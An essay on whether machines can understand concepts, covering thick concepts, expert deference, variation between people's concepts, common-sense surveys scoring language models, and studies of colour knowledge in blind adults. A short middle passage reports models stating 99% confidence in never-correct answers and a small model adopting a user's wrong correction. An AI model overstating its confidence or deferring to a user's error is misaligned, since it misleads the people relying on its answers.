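Philosophers disagree about whether a concept like cruelty can be separated into a description and a condemnation. R. M. Hare thought we could in principle list in neutral terms the features that make an act cruel, and that condemning the act would be a further step. If he was right, a machine could learn from the list alone which acts are cruel.

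John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no such list. A dentist knowingly causes pain without being cruel, and a guest may be cruel just by describing a wonderful party to the one friend who was not invited. If McDowell is right, only someone who grasps why people mind cruelty can see what the cruel cases have in common. Anyone else could learn the old cases but would not know how to apply the concept to new ones.

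More recently, Pekka Väyrynen has argued that speakers usually convey the condemnation by using thick words, but that it is not part of what the words mean. Words like "lewd" support his view, because a historian who finds Victorian attitudes to sex ridiculous can still tell which postcards the Victorians would have called lewd.

The historian also shows that understanding a thick concept does not require sharing the values behind it. Williams thought that an outsider could learn to use a community's thick concepts by imagining its point of view. So even if McDowell is right, a machine need not disapprove of cruelty to understand it. But it must recognise cruelty in unfamiliar cases where a neutral summary, such as "causes pain on purpose", gives the wrong answer.

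Recent proposals for testing models' moral competence have moved in this direction. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish giving morally appropriate answers from giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One of their cases is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A good answer might discuss what it means for the child's biological father to also be its grandfather. A model that objected to the donation as incest would be reacting to a superficial resemblance.

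In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with laypeople and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the laypeople on the kind of short story such tests usually use, which states the morally important facts plainly. When the researchers hid those facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. This is a serious weakness, because cruelty in real life is rarely pointed out. Both results are from 2025, so they may not hold for current models.

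### Should experts hold the rest?

Putnam's division of linguistic labour is the best argument for keeping the threshold at the level laypeople reach. Putnam could use the word "elm" without being able to recognise one, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Research on abstract words also fits this idea. Banks and colleagues report that people feel a greater need for others' help to understand abstract words, and that they ask more questions in conversation when a sentence is abstract.

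But this argument works only if there are experts who know the rest. Nobody can settle what JUSTICE means the way a physicist can settle what INERTIA means, and the people we ask for help with it often end up arguing with us. Kilov and colleagues could recruit philosophers as experts on CRUELTY, but few people would let a philosopher overrule them about whether a remark to their own child was cruel.

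How well laypeople understand a concept also varies unexpectedly. Their understanding of INERTIA is low, since even students who have taken a course get a third or more of the FCI wrong. Their understanding of CRUELTY is quite high, because ordinary adults have had decades of practice at noticing it. To meet a lay standard, a machine would therefore need to understand CRUELTY much better than INERTIA, although INERTIA is the one that people study at university.

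Laypeople are often wrong about concepts that belong to a theory. It seems better to let laypeople decide how much a machine has to know about INERTIA, and to let physicists decide whether what it says is true.

How much more a machine should know depends on the job. Dunlap and colleagues asked models how fast a basketball is going at the bottom of a wooden ramp one metre high. A beginner treats the ball as sliding without friction and gets 4.4 metres per second. Someone who knows that some of the energy goes into making the ball roll, but treats it as solid, gets 3.7. An expert also accounts for the ball being hollow and gets 3.4. All three have some understanding of motion, and the beginner's answer would be good enough for a conversation about why balls speed up on slopes, but not for an engineer.

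The appeal to experts also assumes that whoever knows less will defer to them. When a user asks a chatbot to explain inertia, the chatbot takes the expert's place, and no one else in the conversation can supply what it doesn't know. It can be excused for knowing only what a layperson knows if it recognises its limits and sends the user to someone better informed. But Reid and Galloway found that ChatGPT sometimes reported 99% confidence in answers that were never correct.

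Deferring to whoever is speaking is no better. Dunlap and colleagues also added to the chat a made-up earlier answer to the basketball question, then a user's objection proposing a different answer. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, split its answers almost evenly among the three speeds. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting gave the expert answer in all 60 trials, including 20 in which the earlier answer and the user's correction were both wrong.

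## What is the standard when people do not share the concept?

A physicist can correct a layperson who is wrong about inertia. It is harder to correct someone who thinks a penguin is more like a whale than like a chicken. A biologist can tell her that penguins are birds, but she may already know that and be thinking of how penguins swim. If people differ over a concept as ordinary as PENGUIN, a machine cannot match all of them, even after researchers have chosen a reference group.

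### Which is more like a finch?

Marti and colleagues, who warned that the "average person" may not resemble anyone, also measured how much people differ. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States online and assigned each person one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. Someone assigned "finch" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals and chose which animal in each pair was more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice so that the researchers could check whether people answered consistently.

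People gave the same answer both times for 88% of pairs, so they were not just guessing. The reported agreement between different people averaged only 50%. Marti and colleagues take this to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical comparison. But this cannot be the plain rate at which two people give the same answer. If a share p of people choose one animal and the rest choose the other, the chance that two of them agree is

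p² + (1 − p)²

which is never below one half. It could average 50% only if people split evenly on nearly every pair, and it could not fall to 33%, the lowest figure reported for any of the concepts. The 50% must be some other statistic, which the article does not define.

The pattern of each person's 36 answers is better evidence. If everyone had the same concept of a finch and sometimes made mistakes, people would depart from the usual answers at random. If there were several concepts of a finch, some people would give similar answers to each other on many pairs and differ from everyone else.

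To look for such groups, Marti and colleagues used a method called a Chinese restaurant process, which treats the groups as restaurant tables. Everyone starts at one table, and then each person in turn can stay, join another table or start a new one. People tend to end up with others who gave similar answers, but they are also more likely to join larger tables, which keeps the number of tables down. Without that limit, each person could have a separate table, which would fit the answers perfectly but explain nothing, while a single table for everyone would predict the answers badly. The method also allows for as much inconsistency at each table as the researchers found in individuals.

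With up to about 100 people per concept, this produced 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. A sample of this size will miss rare variants, so the team borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to see. In its basic form, the number of unseen variants is roughly

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For example, four people on their own and two pairs would suggest 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 more variants. Using a refined version, the team estimated that the population has between about 5 and 50 variants of each concept.

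The number of variants matters because people often have different ones. The chance that two random people share a variant was only 14% to 70% for the animals, depending on the animal, and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and their answers showed similar numbers of variants. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

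These numbers depend on the method. If people differed only in how much weight they give to size when comparing animals, from none to a great deal, there would be no distinct variants, but the method might still divide people into several groups. Some participants may also have remembered their first answers, which would make arbitrary choices look stable. But more questions or a more diverse sample might have revealed more variation. The study is good evidence that people differ in consistent ways, but weaker evidence for any particular number of variants.

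### Why people do not notice

Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. On average they guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%, and even people with very rare answers tended to think most others agreed with them.

How accurately people estimate the number of others who share their beliefs may depend on the subject. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that people overestimate this number for beliefs about religion but are almost exactly right, on average, for technical topics. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* describes evidence that people choosing between two options tend to be more confident when more people make the same choice. So people may have some sense of when they are in a minority,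 even if they cannot accurately estimate its size.

Ordinary conversation does little to reveal these differences. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, describe the usual view that people learn from each other which concepts go with which words. A child who thinks "dog" means any four-legged mammal will soon find out she is wrong, because nobody will understand her when she calls a sheep a dog. But a man who thinks finches are rather like chickens could talk about birds for decades without causing confusion.

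When people do not share a concept, someone who judges a machine by her own sense of what people think will probably still expect most people to agree with her. A machine that gives a different answer will therefore seem strange to her, even if its answer is the more common one.

### How common is common sense?

People rarely need to compare finches with chickens, so disagreement about that may not matter much. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) studied something closer to everyday knowledge, using 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as common sense, from plain facts to sayings. Each of 2,046 people read 50 claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

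Whiting and Watts count a claim as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they agree. If p is the share of people who accept the claim, then

consensus = 2 × |p − ½|

so a claim that splits people evenly scores 0, and one that everybody accepts, or everybody rejects, scores 1. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer. The overall score is the square root of consensus times awareness. For instance, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 of them expected most people to agree. This gives a consensus of 73%, an awareness of 95% and a score of 83%. By contrast, only 12 of 21 agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of just 14%.

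Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Is Common Sense* reports that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to how commonsensical a person was, though people better at understanding others' thoughts scored higher. If so, a test designer who surveyed only graduates would probably still find a lot of disagreement.

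Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who share a whole set of beliefs. In a sample of 50 claims, only about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half, according to Liu's reading-group slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)* (Liu, 2024). A statistical model predicted most of these answers because no one could rate all 4,407 claims, according to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*.

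The figure of 8% sounds worse than it is, for the same reason that few educated adults would get full marks on a long test of general knowledge. A quarter of 50 claims is about 13. If 82% of people gave the usual answer to each of 13 claims, and their answers were independent, the share who gave all 13 usual answers would be

0.82¹³ ≈ 0.08

It would therefore be unreasonable to require a machine to share all of a community's common sense.

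### "Equality" in English and Mandarin

Differences between languages can make people seem to disagree about one concept when they are thinking of two. Vargas and Just (2022), in *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, scanned people's brains while they thought about 28 abstract concepts, and analysed results from nine native speakers of English and seven of Mandarin. Before the scan, participants wrote down three properties of each concept. For "equality", English speakers tended to think partly of social equality, while Mandarin speakers tended to think of mathematical equality.

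The Mandarin participants saw the word 相等 (xiāngděng), which is used for equal amounts. Mandarin has another word, 平等 (píngděng), for equality between people, whereas English uses "equality" for both. The difference therefore does not show that Mandarin speakers have an unusual idea of social equality. Vargas and Just also attribute it to the meanings of the words, not to how the two groups' brains work.

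English speakers did not all respond to the word "equality" in the same way either. The researchers trained a program on the brain activity of all but one of the English speakers, then had it identify which concept the remaining person was thinking about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program averaged 0.74 across the 28 concepts but only 0.58 on "equality", its worst result. Perhaps some people thought of sums and others of rights, though a study of nine people cannot establish this.

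A survey of which sense of "equality" is more common would not help a translation program much. If the program translates "equality before the law" with the word for equal amounts, it has chosen the wrong concept, and the rest of the sentence should have been enough to identify the right one.

### Different concepts or different conceptions?

The two senses of "equality" have different contents, but the variants of FINCH probably do not. People who disagree about whether a finch is more like a chicken or a penguin are still thinking about the same birds, so they share the concept and differ only in their conceptions of finches. If an ornithologist told them that a bird they had called a finch was a sparrow, most would presumably accept this, as Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction about arthritis.

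The comparisons may not even show that much, because two people with identical beliefs about penguins could give different answers if one was thinking about ancestry and the other about swimming. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on the respect in which people compare things, and that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may differ over what "graceful" means rather than over seals. They reply that, on some theories, the meaning of a concept depends on the features people connect with it. But Williamson's examples of competent speakers who reject even obvious truths about vixens are a reason to doubt such theories.

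Kabbach and Herbelot similarly argue that variation on the surface can hide a shared structure. They tested this with computer models that learn word meanings from which words appear near each other in a collection of text. Adjusting these models to match people's similarity ratings more closely did not reliably make their overall structures more alike. People's ratings could be an equally poor guide to how similar their concepts are.

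Some disagreements concern what a word applies to. In 1973 the linguist William Labov reported that people drew the line between cups and bowls in different places as the width and height of a container changed. No expert on cups could settle the matter for them.

The objection is therefore right about finches but not about cups. A machine can still have the concept FINCH if it compares finches with chickens more readily than most people do. Whether its conception is suitable depends on what someone wants from it. The publisher choosing a bird for an alphabet book, for instance, cares what most readers think birds are like. With CUP, people disagree even about what the word refers to.

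### When does the evening start?

EVENING is like CUP in this respect. Suppose that 50% of the people in a town think the evening starts at five, 30% think it starts at six, and 20% think it starts at seven. The chance that two random people agree is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Suppose half the people in a town say that evening starts at five, and the rest give various other times. A machine that always says five will agree with 50% of the townspeople, which is more often than they agree with each other. Measured by agreement, the machine does better than the average person, even though half the town would say it is wrong about when evening starts.

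A machine that adopts the most common variant of a concept will always match people at least as often as a random person does. Its chance of matching is the share of people who hold that variant. The chance that two random people match is an average of every variant's share, weighted by those same shares, so it can't exceed the largest one.

The same reasoning limits how well a machine could do with the concepts that Marti and colleagues studied. If two people match with probability s, the share of people who hold the most common variant of a concept must lie between s and √s. For the animal with the least agreement, s is 0.14, so that share is at most 37%. For the animal with the most agreement, s is 0.70, so the share is between 70% and 84%. For the politicians, the upper limit ranges from 36% to 57%. A machine that matched the most common concept of a politician might therefore differ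 from most of its users.

Designers of computer interfaces ran into this problem decades ago. Kabbach and Herbelot cite research in which people agreed on what to call a computer function only 7% to 18% of the time. A program that recognised only the most popular name for each function would have frustrated most of its users.

Instead of requiring the machine to match the majority, a tester could, for example, accept any answer within the range that people give, or require the machine to work out what each speaker means. The table shows how four machines would do in the town.

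| Machine | Matches the majority or largest group | Falls within the human range | Recognises what each speaker means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always starts the evening at five | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always starts it at seven | No | Yes | No |
| Always starts it at noon | No | No | No |
| Assumes five unless the speaker seems to mean something else | Yes, at first | Yes | Usually |

### Scoring models as survey respondents

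Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used Whiting and Watts's survey to compare language models with individual people in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They put the same 4,407 claims and two questions to 35 models, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model scored well if it agreed with the majority of people and correctly predicted what the majority thought, since there was no answer key. They scored each person in the same way, and compared each model with each person on the 50 claims that person had rated.

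The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third of people, and 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. Many of these models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

Scoring below the median doesn't mean a system lacks common sense, because half of all people score below it too. If the standard is the human range, Claude 3 Opus falls well within it, but one version of Llama 2 does not, because almost no one scored lower.

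The score also penalises models for disagreeing with very small majorities. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing that 80% of success is showing up, although nine of the 21 people who rated the claim disagreed too. If two of the 12 who agreed had changed their minds, Claude would have been in the majority. When raters are this evenly split, it would be fairer to accept either answer.

Nguyen and colleagues' approach still improves on a fixed answer key. They cite an audit of common-sense benchmarks in which fresh labelling contradicted up to a quarter of the answers marked correct.

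But a single score can fall within the human range even when a model's judgments follow a different pattern from people's. Gemini Pro 1.0, for example, scored above the human median. The team also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes, and measured how much this population agreed about each claim. Gemini's population agreed more about figures of speech, such as "The clash of ideas brings forth the spark of truth", than about literal statements, while people show the opposite pattern.

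A better test is whether a person might give the machine's whole pattern of answers. Researchers could add the machine to Marti and colleagues' data as one more participant and see whether its answers place it in a group with people. Failing to join a group would not prove that it misunderstands the concept, because some of the people may not have joined one either. The comparison also has to exclude people who were careless or did not know the word, or almost any pattern of answers would fall within the human range. So researchers have to decide who understands the concept before measuring how much those people vary.

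### Working out what a speaker means

A machine that always starts the evening at seven falls within the human range, but it would annoy the 80% of people who start it earlier. They need a machine that adjusts to what each user means. If a user writes "late afternoon, about half past five", she does not start the evening at five. That leaves the 30% of the town who say six and the 20% who say seven, so the chance that she means six is now 60%.

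The machine can also ask users what they mean. If it asks every user whether half past five counts as evening, half will say yes, which means their evening starts at five. If it assumes that evening starts at six for the rest, it will be right about 80% of people overall, compared with 50% if it doesn't ask. A second question would resolve the remaining cases, but few people want a chatbot to question them about every word. For most words, it makes sense to assume the most common meaning until there is some sign that the speaker means something else.

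To do this, a machine has to account for differences among people. Nguyen and colleagues' results are not very encouraging for the models they tested. The level of agreement about each claim in the imaginary populations correlated with the level among real people at 0.43 at best, and at only 0.13 for GPT-4o. By comparison, the levels in two random halves of the real people correlated at 0.60. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when people were divided. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this comes from the later stages of training, which push a model towards a single preferred answer.

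The models did better together than individually. A formula combining all 35 explained 36% of the variation in people's scores for claims not used to fit it (a correlation of 0.60). One half of the people predicted the other half's scores about as well, but this comparison favors the models because averages from half the people are noisier than averages from all of them. The formula also relied on human answers to set each model's weight.

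A machine that can predict how a population divides might still fail to recognise what one person means. A researcher could test this directly with Marti and colleagues' data by showing a machine ten of a participant's 36 answers and asking it to predict the other 26. Even a perfect predictor would get some wrong, because people are not fully consistent. If people give the answer they lean towards with probability q, they will repeat themselves with probability q² + (1 − q)². A repeat rate of 0.88 implies that q is about 0.94, so the highest score to expect is around 94%.

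Other people should take the same test as the machine. They may not do very well, since Marti and colleagues' participants were bad at judging whether others would agree with them. So a machine might recognise what a speaker means better than people do and still make many mistakes.

Sometimes a machine can cooperate with people without finding out what they mean. An assistant arranging a call "in the evening" between three people can suggest eight o'clock, which all of them count as evening. Their views of when evening starts differ but are compatible. Kabbach and Herbelot think that communication in general works more like this, with people avoiding conflict rather than agreeing as much as possible. In their study, they used computer models built from different texts to represent speakers with different backgrounds. They could often bring two models closer together by using parts of each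 that did not match. This shows that coordination without agreement is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence about how often people manage it, because nobody in the study held a conversation.

A listener can recognise what a speaker means and still correct him, as the doctor did with Burge's patient. But if a patient tells a medical chatbot that his headaches come on in the evening, and he turns out to mean after seven, the chatbot has nothing to correct and should record "after seven".

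## Can a system understand what it has never experienced?

A medical chatbot can record when a patient's headaches start, but it has never had a headache. Many people suspect that this alone stops it from understanding what the patient means. This suspicion is hard to test on most adults, because they have had headaches, seen red and tasted salt. People born blind offer better evidence, because they have heard others talk about colour all their lives without seeing it.

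In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke thought that a person could not understand a color just by being told about it. He argued that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact, but might think "yellow" described how the petals feel.

### Parrots, ostriches and giraffes

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also scored how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles, with a higher score meaning that the feature is easier to put into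 words.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour they are.

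The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Among blind people, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Similar reasoning may have led 55% of them to say sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted people said skin. The blind participants were more often right about sharks, which do have scales, though they are too fine to see easily.

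Some sighted people also rely on an animal's kind more than its looks. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* notes that experts, and people who live in closer contact with nature, tend to compare animals by behaviour and ecology more than by appearance.

Lack of sight may not explain all of the difference between the groups. The groups also disagreed about what animals eat, and blind participants rated the animals as less familiar overall. Some blind participants may have learned less about animals.

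### Yellow bananas and black polar bears

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at colour in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. They ran three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people, which Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants.

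The results suggest almost the opposite of Locke's view, which was that a blind person could learn facts like this but could not really grasp colour. Blind and sighted participants both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power, which nobody could have seen or read about. The two groups explained colours in similar ways too. For things like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see.

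In *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Rosen reports that some blind participants reasoned that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat. They were wrong about the bears' fur, but black surfaces do absorb heat. Blind people also share some of sighted people's vaguer associations with colours. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

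None of these people thinks that yellow is a texture, as Locke's blind man does. They seem to understand the word "yellow", although they do not know what yellow looks like. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who lacks that knowledge also lacks a concept.

### Mary and the tomato

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn for the first time what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind.

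Many philosophers who think that everything is physical reply that Mary acquires a new concept of an experience she already knew about in scientific terms, rather than learning a new fact. This reply requires phenomenal concepts, which a thinker can have only after the relevant experience. If RED is a phenomenal concept, people born blind do not have it, and neither does any machine without visual experience.

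Derek Ball argued in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts. His argument relies on social externalism, the view on which Burge's patient can think about arthritis despite being wrong about what it is. Mary uses the English word "red" in her room, reads what sighted people write about it, and would accept their corrections. On Burge's view, this is enough for her to have the concept the word expresses. Since she has it before she sees anything red, it is not a phenomenal concept. The same argument applies to "pain", "salty" and any other word people use for an experience.

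One reply is that the word "red" expresses two concepts. Anyone can acquire the first, RED-N, by reading and talking. The second, RED-P, requires having seen red. Mary has only RED-N while she is in the room, and deferring to other speakers cannot give her RED-P.

This reply has problems. Suppose that Mary writes to a sighted friend that seeing red is a conscious experience, and he writes back that he agrees. If he is thinking with RED-P, he and Mary have different thoughts, even though they seem to agree completely. If he has both concepts, a defender of the reply has to explain which one he is using and why he has never noticed that the word is ambiguous. If he doesn't have RED-P, seeing red was not enough to give it to him, and it is unclear what would be.

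The first of these consequences seems acceptable. Two people can talk about the same shape even if one thinks of it as a square and the other as a regular diamond. Mary and her friend could likewise talk about the same colour using different concepts. But if RED-N is enough for Mary to discuss red with people who have seen it, it also seems enough for understanding a sentence such as "rashes are often red". So even if phenomenal concepts exist, a machine without them might still understand what people say about colour.

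Mary still gains something when she sees the tomato. The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed that she gains abilities, such as recognising red at a glance and imagining it afterwards. On this view, she already had the concept RED, and seeing the tomato improved her mastery of it. Some of that improvement may not require experience, since a simple program with a camera can pick out ripe tomatoes, and few people think it experiences anything. It is harder to say whether a machine could imagine red.

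### The parity argument

The evidence about blind people supports a short argument about machines:

1. People born blind can understand the word "red".
2. They have never seen red.
3. Therefore, never having seen red does not by itself prevent someone from understanding the word.
4. Therefore, it should not by itself disqualify a machine.

Anyone who rejects the first premise must say that blind people do not know what they are talking about when they talk about red. The experiments on colour make that hard to believe. Banks and colleagues describe a person born blind who wants a shirt to match their trousers. This person cannot see whether the colours match, but can ask a friend and knows exactly what the question means.

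The argument removes only one objection to machine understanding, that a system cannot understand what it has never experienced. It does not show that any particular system does understand. For example, a doorbell has never seen red, and the argument gives no reason to think that it understands colour.

When Kim and colleagues compared how each person sorted animals by colour with how the sighted group did, the average correlation was 0.53 for sighted people and 0.12 for blind people. Every blind participant was distinguishable from the sighted group on colour, so all of them would fail a test that required a typical sighted person's knowledge of animal colours.

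A text-only language model might pass this test. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that a text-only version of GPT-4 correctly describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person has read, so it has had more chances to encounter such facts, and it would be strange to infer from its answers that it understands colour better than blind adults do. Smaller models sometimes call bananas green, perhaps because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual.

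### Lacking one sense and lacking them all

A critic of the parity argument can point out that a blind person lacks one sense, while a text-only model lacks all of them. Locke's reasoning strengthens this objection. He thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because blind people have felt shapes. A text-only model has never felt a shape, so on his view it would understand ROUND no better than a blind person understands RED.

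Reinboth and Farkaš say that concepts get their meaning directly, through perception, action and emotion, and indirectly, through language and social contact. They think the indirect route ultimately depends on the direct one. To show why, they imagine a traveller in a country where every word and gesture is unfamiliar. Listening to more conversation would not help her, because she could not connect any of it to anything she already knew. A text-only model seems to be in her position, except that it has no earlier experience of the world to draw on.

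Blind people use their other senses to fill gaps. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) asked blind and sighted people to act out words without speaking. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up, such as bananas. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and later earned a degree and wrote books. By her own account, she first grasped that things have names when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her case shows how much a person can learn with little perceptual contact with the world, but she still had her sense of touch.

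Colour is a better test of what language can do alone, because nobody can touch or hear it. A blind person's knowledge of which things are red must come mostly from other people. She might still understand colour partly by analogy with sound. If she can hear, she knows that one note can be closer to a second than to a third, and can suppose that red and orange are related in a similar way. A text-only model has never heard a note, so if this analogy is important, the model should do noticeably worse on colour than blind people do.

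Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the objects that many colours would help.

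Individual sighted people's answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the average answers of a separate group of 40 sighted people. For individual blind people, the correlation with the same averages was 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individual sighted and blind people at only about 0.50. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully capture human performance.

But an average of 40 people's answers is much less noisy than the answers of a single respondent, so these figures make GPT-4 look worse than it was. The researchers also report a measure of agreement within each group, Kendall's W, which makes a fairer comparison possible. With n people, the average correlation between two of them is

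(n × W − 1) / (n − 1)

Among the 19 sighted people in the smaller group, W was 0.57, so the average correlation between two of them was about 0.55. Among the blind people, W was 0.54, which gives an average correlation of 0.51. GPT-4 therefore correlated with individual people almost as strongly as they correlated with others in their own group.

This is a surprisingly good result for a system with no senses, although a few answers were odd. For example, GPT-4 gave scrapbooking tape far more colours than people did. The result does not show how GPT-4 reached its answers. A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 similarly wrote that colourful illustrations make the stories more engaging, but it may have been repeating a common remark. Although it had never seen an instruction manual, it began its explanation of that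 answer with "Most I've seen".

### What language models miss about the senses

If language carries some kinds of knowledge better than others, a model that learns from text should match people closely on some features of concepts and poorly on others. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023 preprint; revised version published in 2025), using 4,442 words that people had already rated for two large surveys. Seven of the ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is, how large a thing it refers to and how easy it is to picture. The other eleven covered how much people experience something through each of six senses or by moving each of five parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same words, following nearly the same instructions.

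| Correlation with people's average ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven sensory and motor features (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy something is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models did best at rating how pleasant a word is, with correlations above 0.90, and were generally weaker on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of the models with individual people. GPT-4 matched individuals about as well as they matched each other on sight, touch, taste, sensations inside the body and movements of the hand or arm, but not on hearing, smell or movements of other body parts.

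GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely connected with sight in people's ratings. Across the 18 features, the correlation between the size of the improvement and the strength of the connection with sight was 0.77. The researchers suggest that this is because GPT-4 learned from pictures as well as text, and that the pictures also helped with related features such as touch.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two models differ in many ways that OpenAI has not made public, and GPT-3.5 had the most room to improve on some of the visual features. GPT-4 also came to match people on taste, although it had never tasted anything. There is also some doubt about whether the version of GPT-4 that researchers tested had learned from images, because Hauptman and colleagues describe theirs as trained only on text.

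Another difficulty is that the survey questions ask how much the rater experiences something through each sense. A machine with no senses that answered truthfully about itself would give the lowest rating every time and score very poorly. To do well, a model has to predict what people would say about their own experience. The study therefore measures knowledge about human experience, which a system can have without the experience itself.

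That knowledge can also improve without any new sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained models on some of the human sensory ratings, which substantially improved the models' own ratings. At least part of the original gap therefore came from missing information, which more text could supply.

The cleanest experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from anything besides text. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that if a text-only system and one connected to the world showed no measurable difference, there would be little basis for saying that the connection matters for the questions at hand. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, also see language models as useful for separating what people learn through language and what they learn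 through their senses. No published study seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' comparison using the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap in hearing, smell and movement remains.

### Sharing a way of life

Some followers of Wittgenstein would deny that a machine understood even if it had a camera, a microphone and an artificial nose. Wittgenstein held that words have meaning as part of activities that people share, such as giving orders, telling jokes and buying apples. He called these activities language games and said that they belong to a form of life. He wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it.

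On this view, the parity argument compares blind people and machines in the wrong respect. Blind people shop for red shirts, wait at crossings for drivers to get a red light, and laugh when someone tells them that their socks don't match. They take part in the life in which people use the word "red", so it matters little that they cannot see the colour. A machine does not take part in that life, so giving it a camera would not help it understand the word.

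In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. When someone tells us it is raining, for example, we assume they know about weather, have felt rain on their skin and have perhaps forgotten an umbrella.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) suggests that a language model might lack the position needed to make a real commitment. When a person talks to a model, only the person decides whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for what happens next, and the answer has practical standing only if people accept it. Fenoglio argues that to make a real commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction them. Better performance can't give a machine this position, because the position is not an ability, but Fenoglio leaves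 open whether future institutions could.

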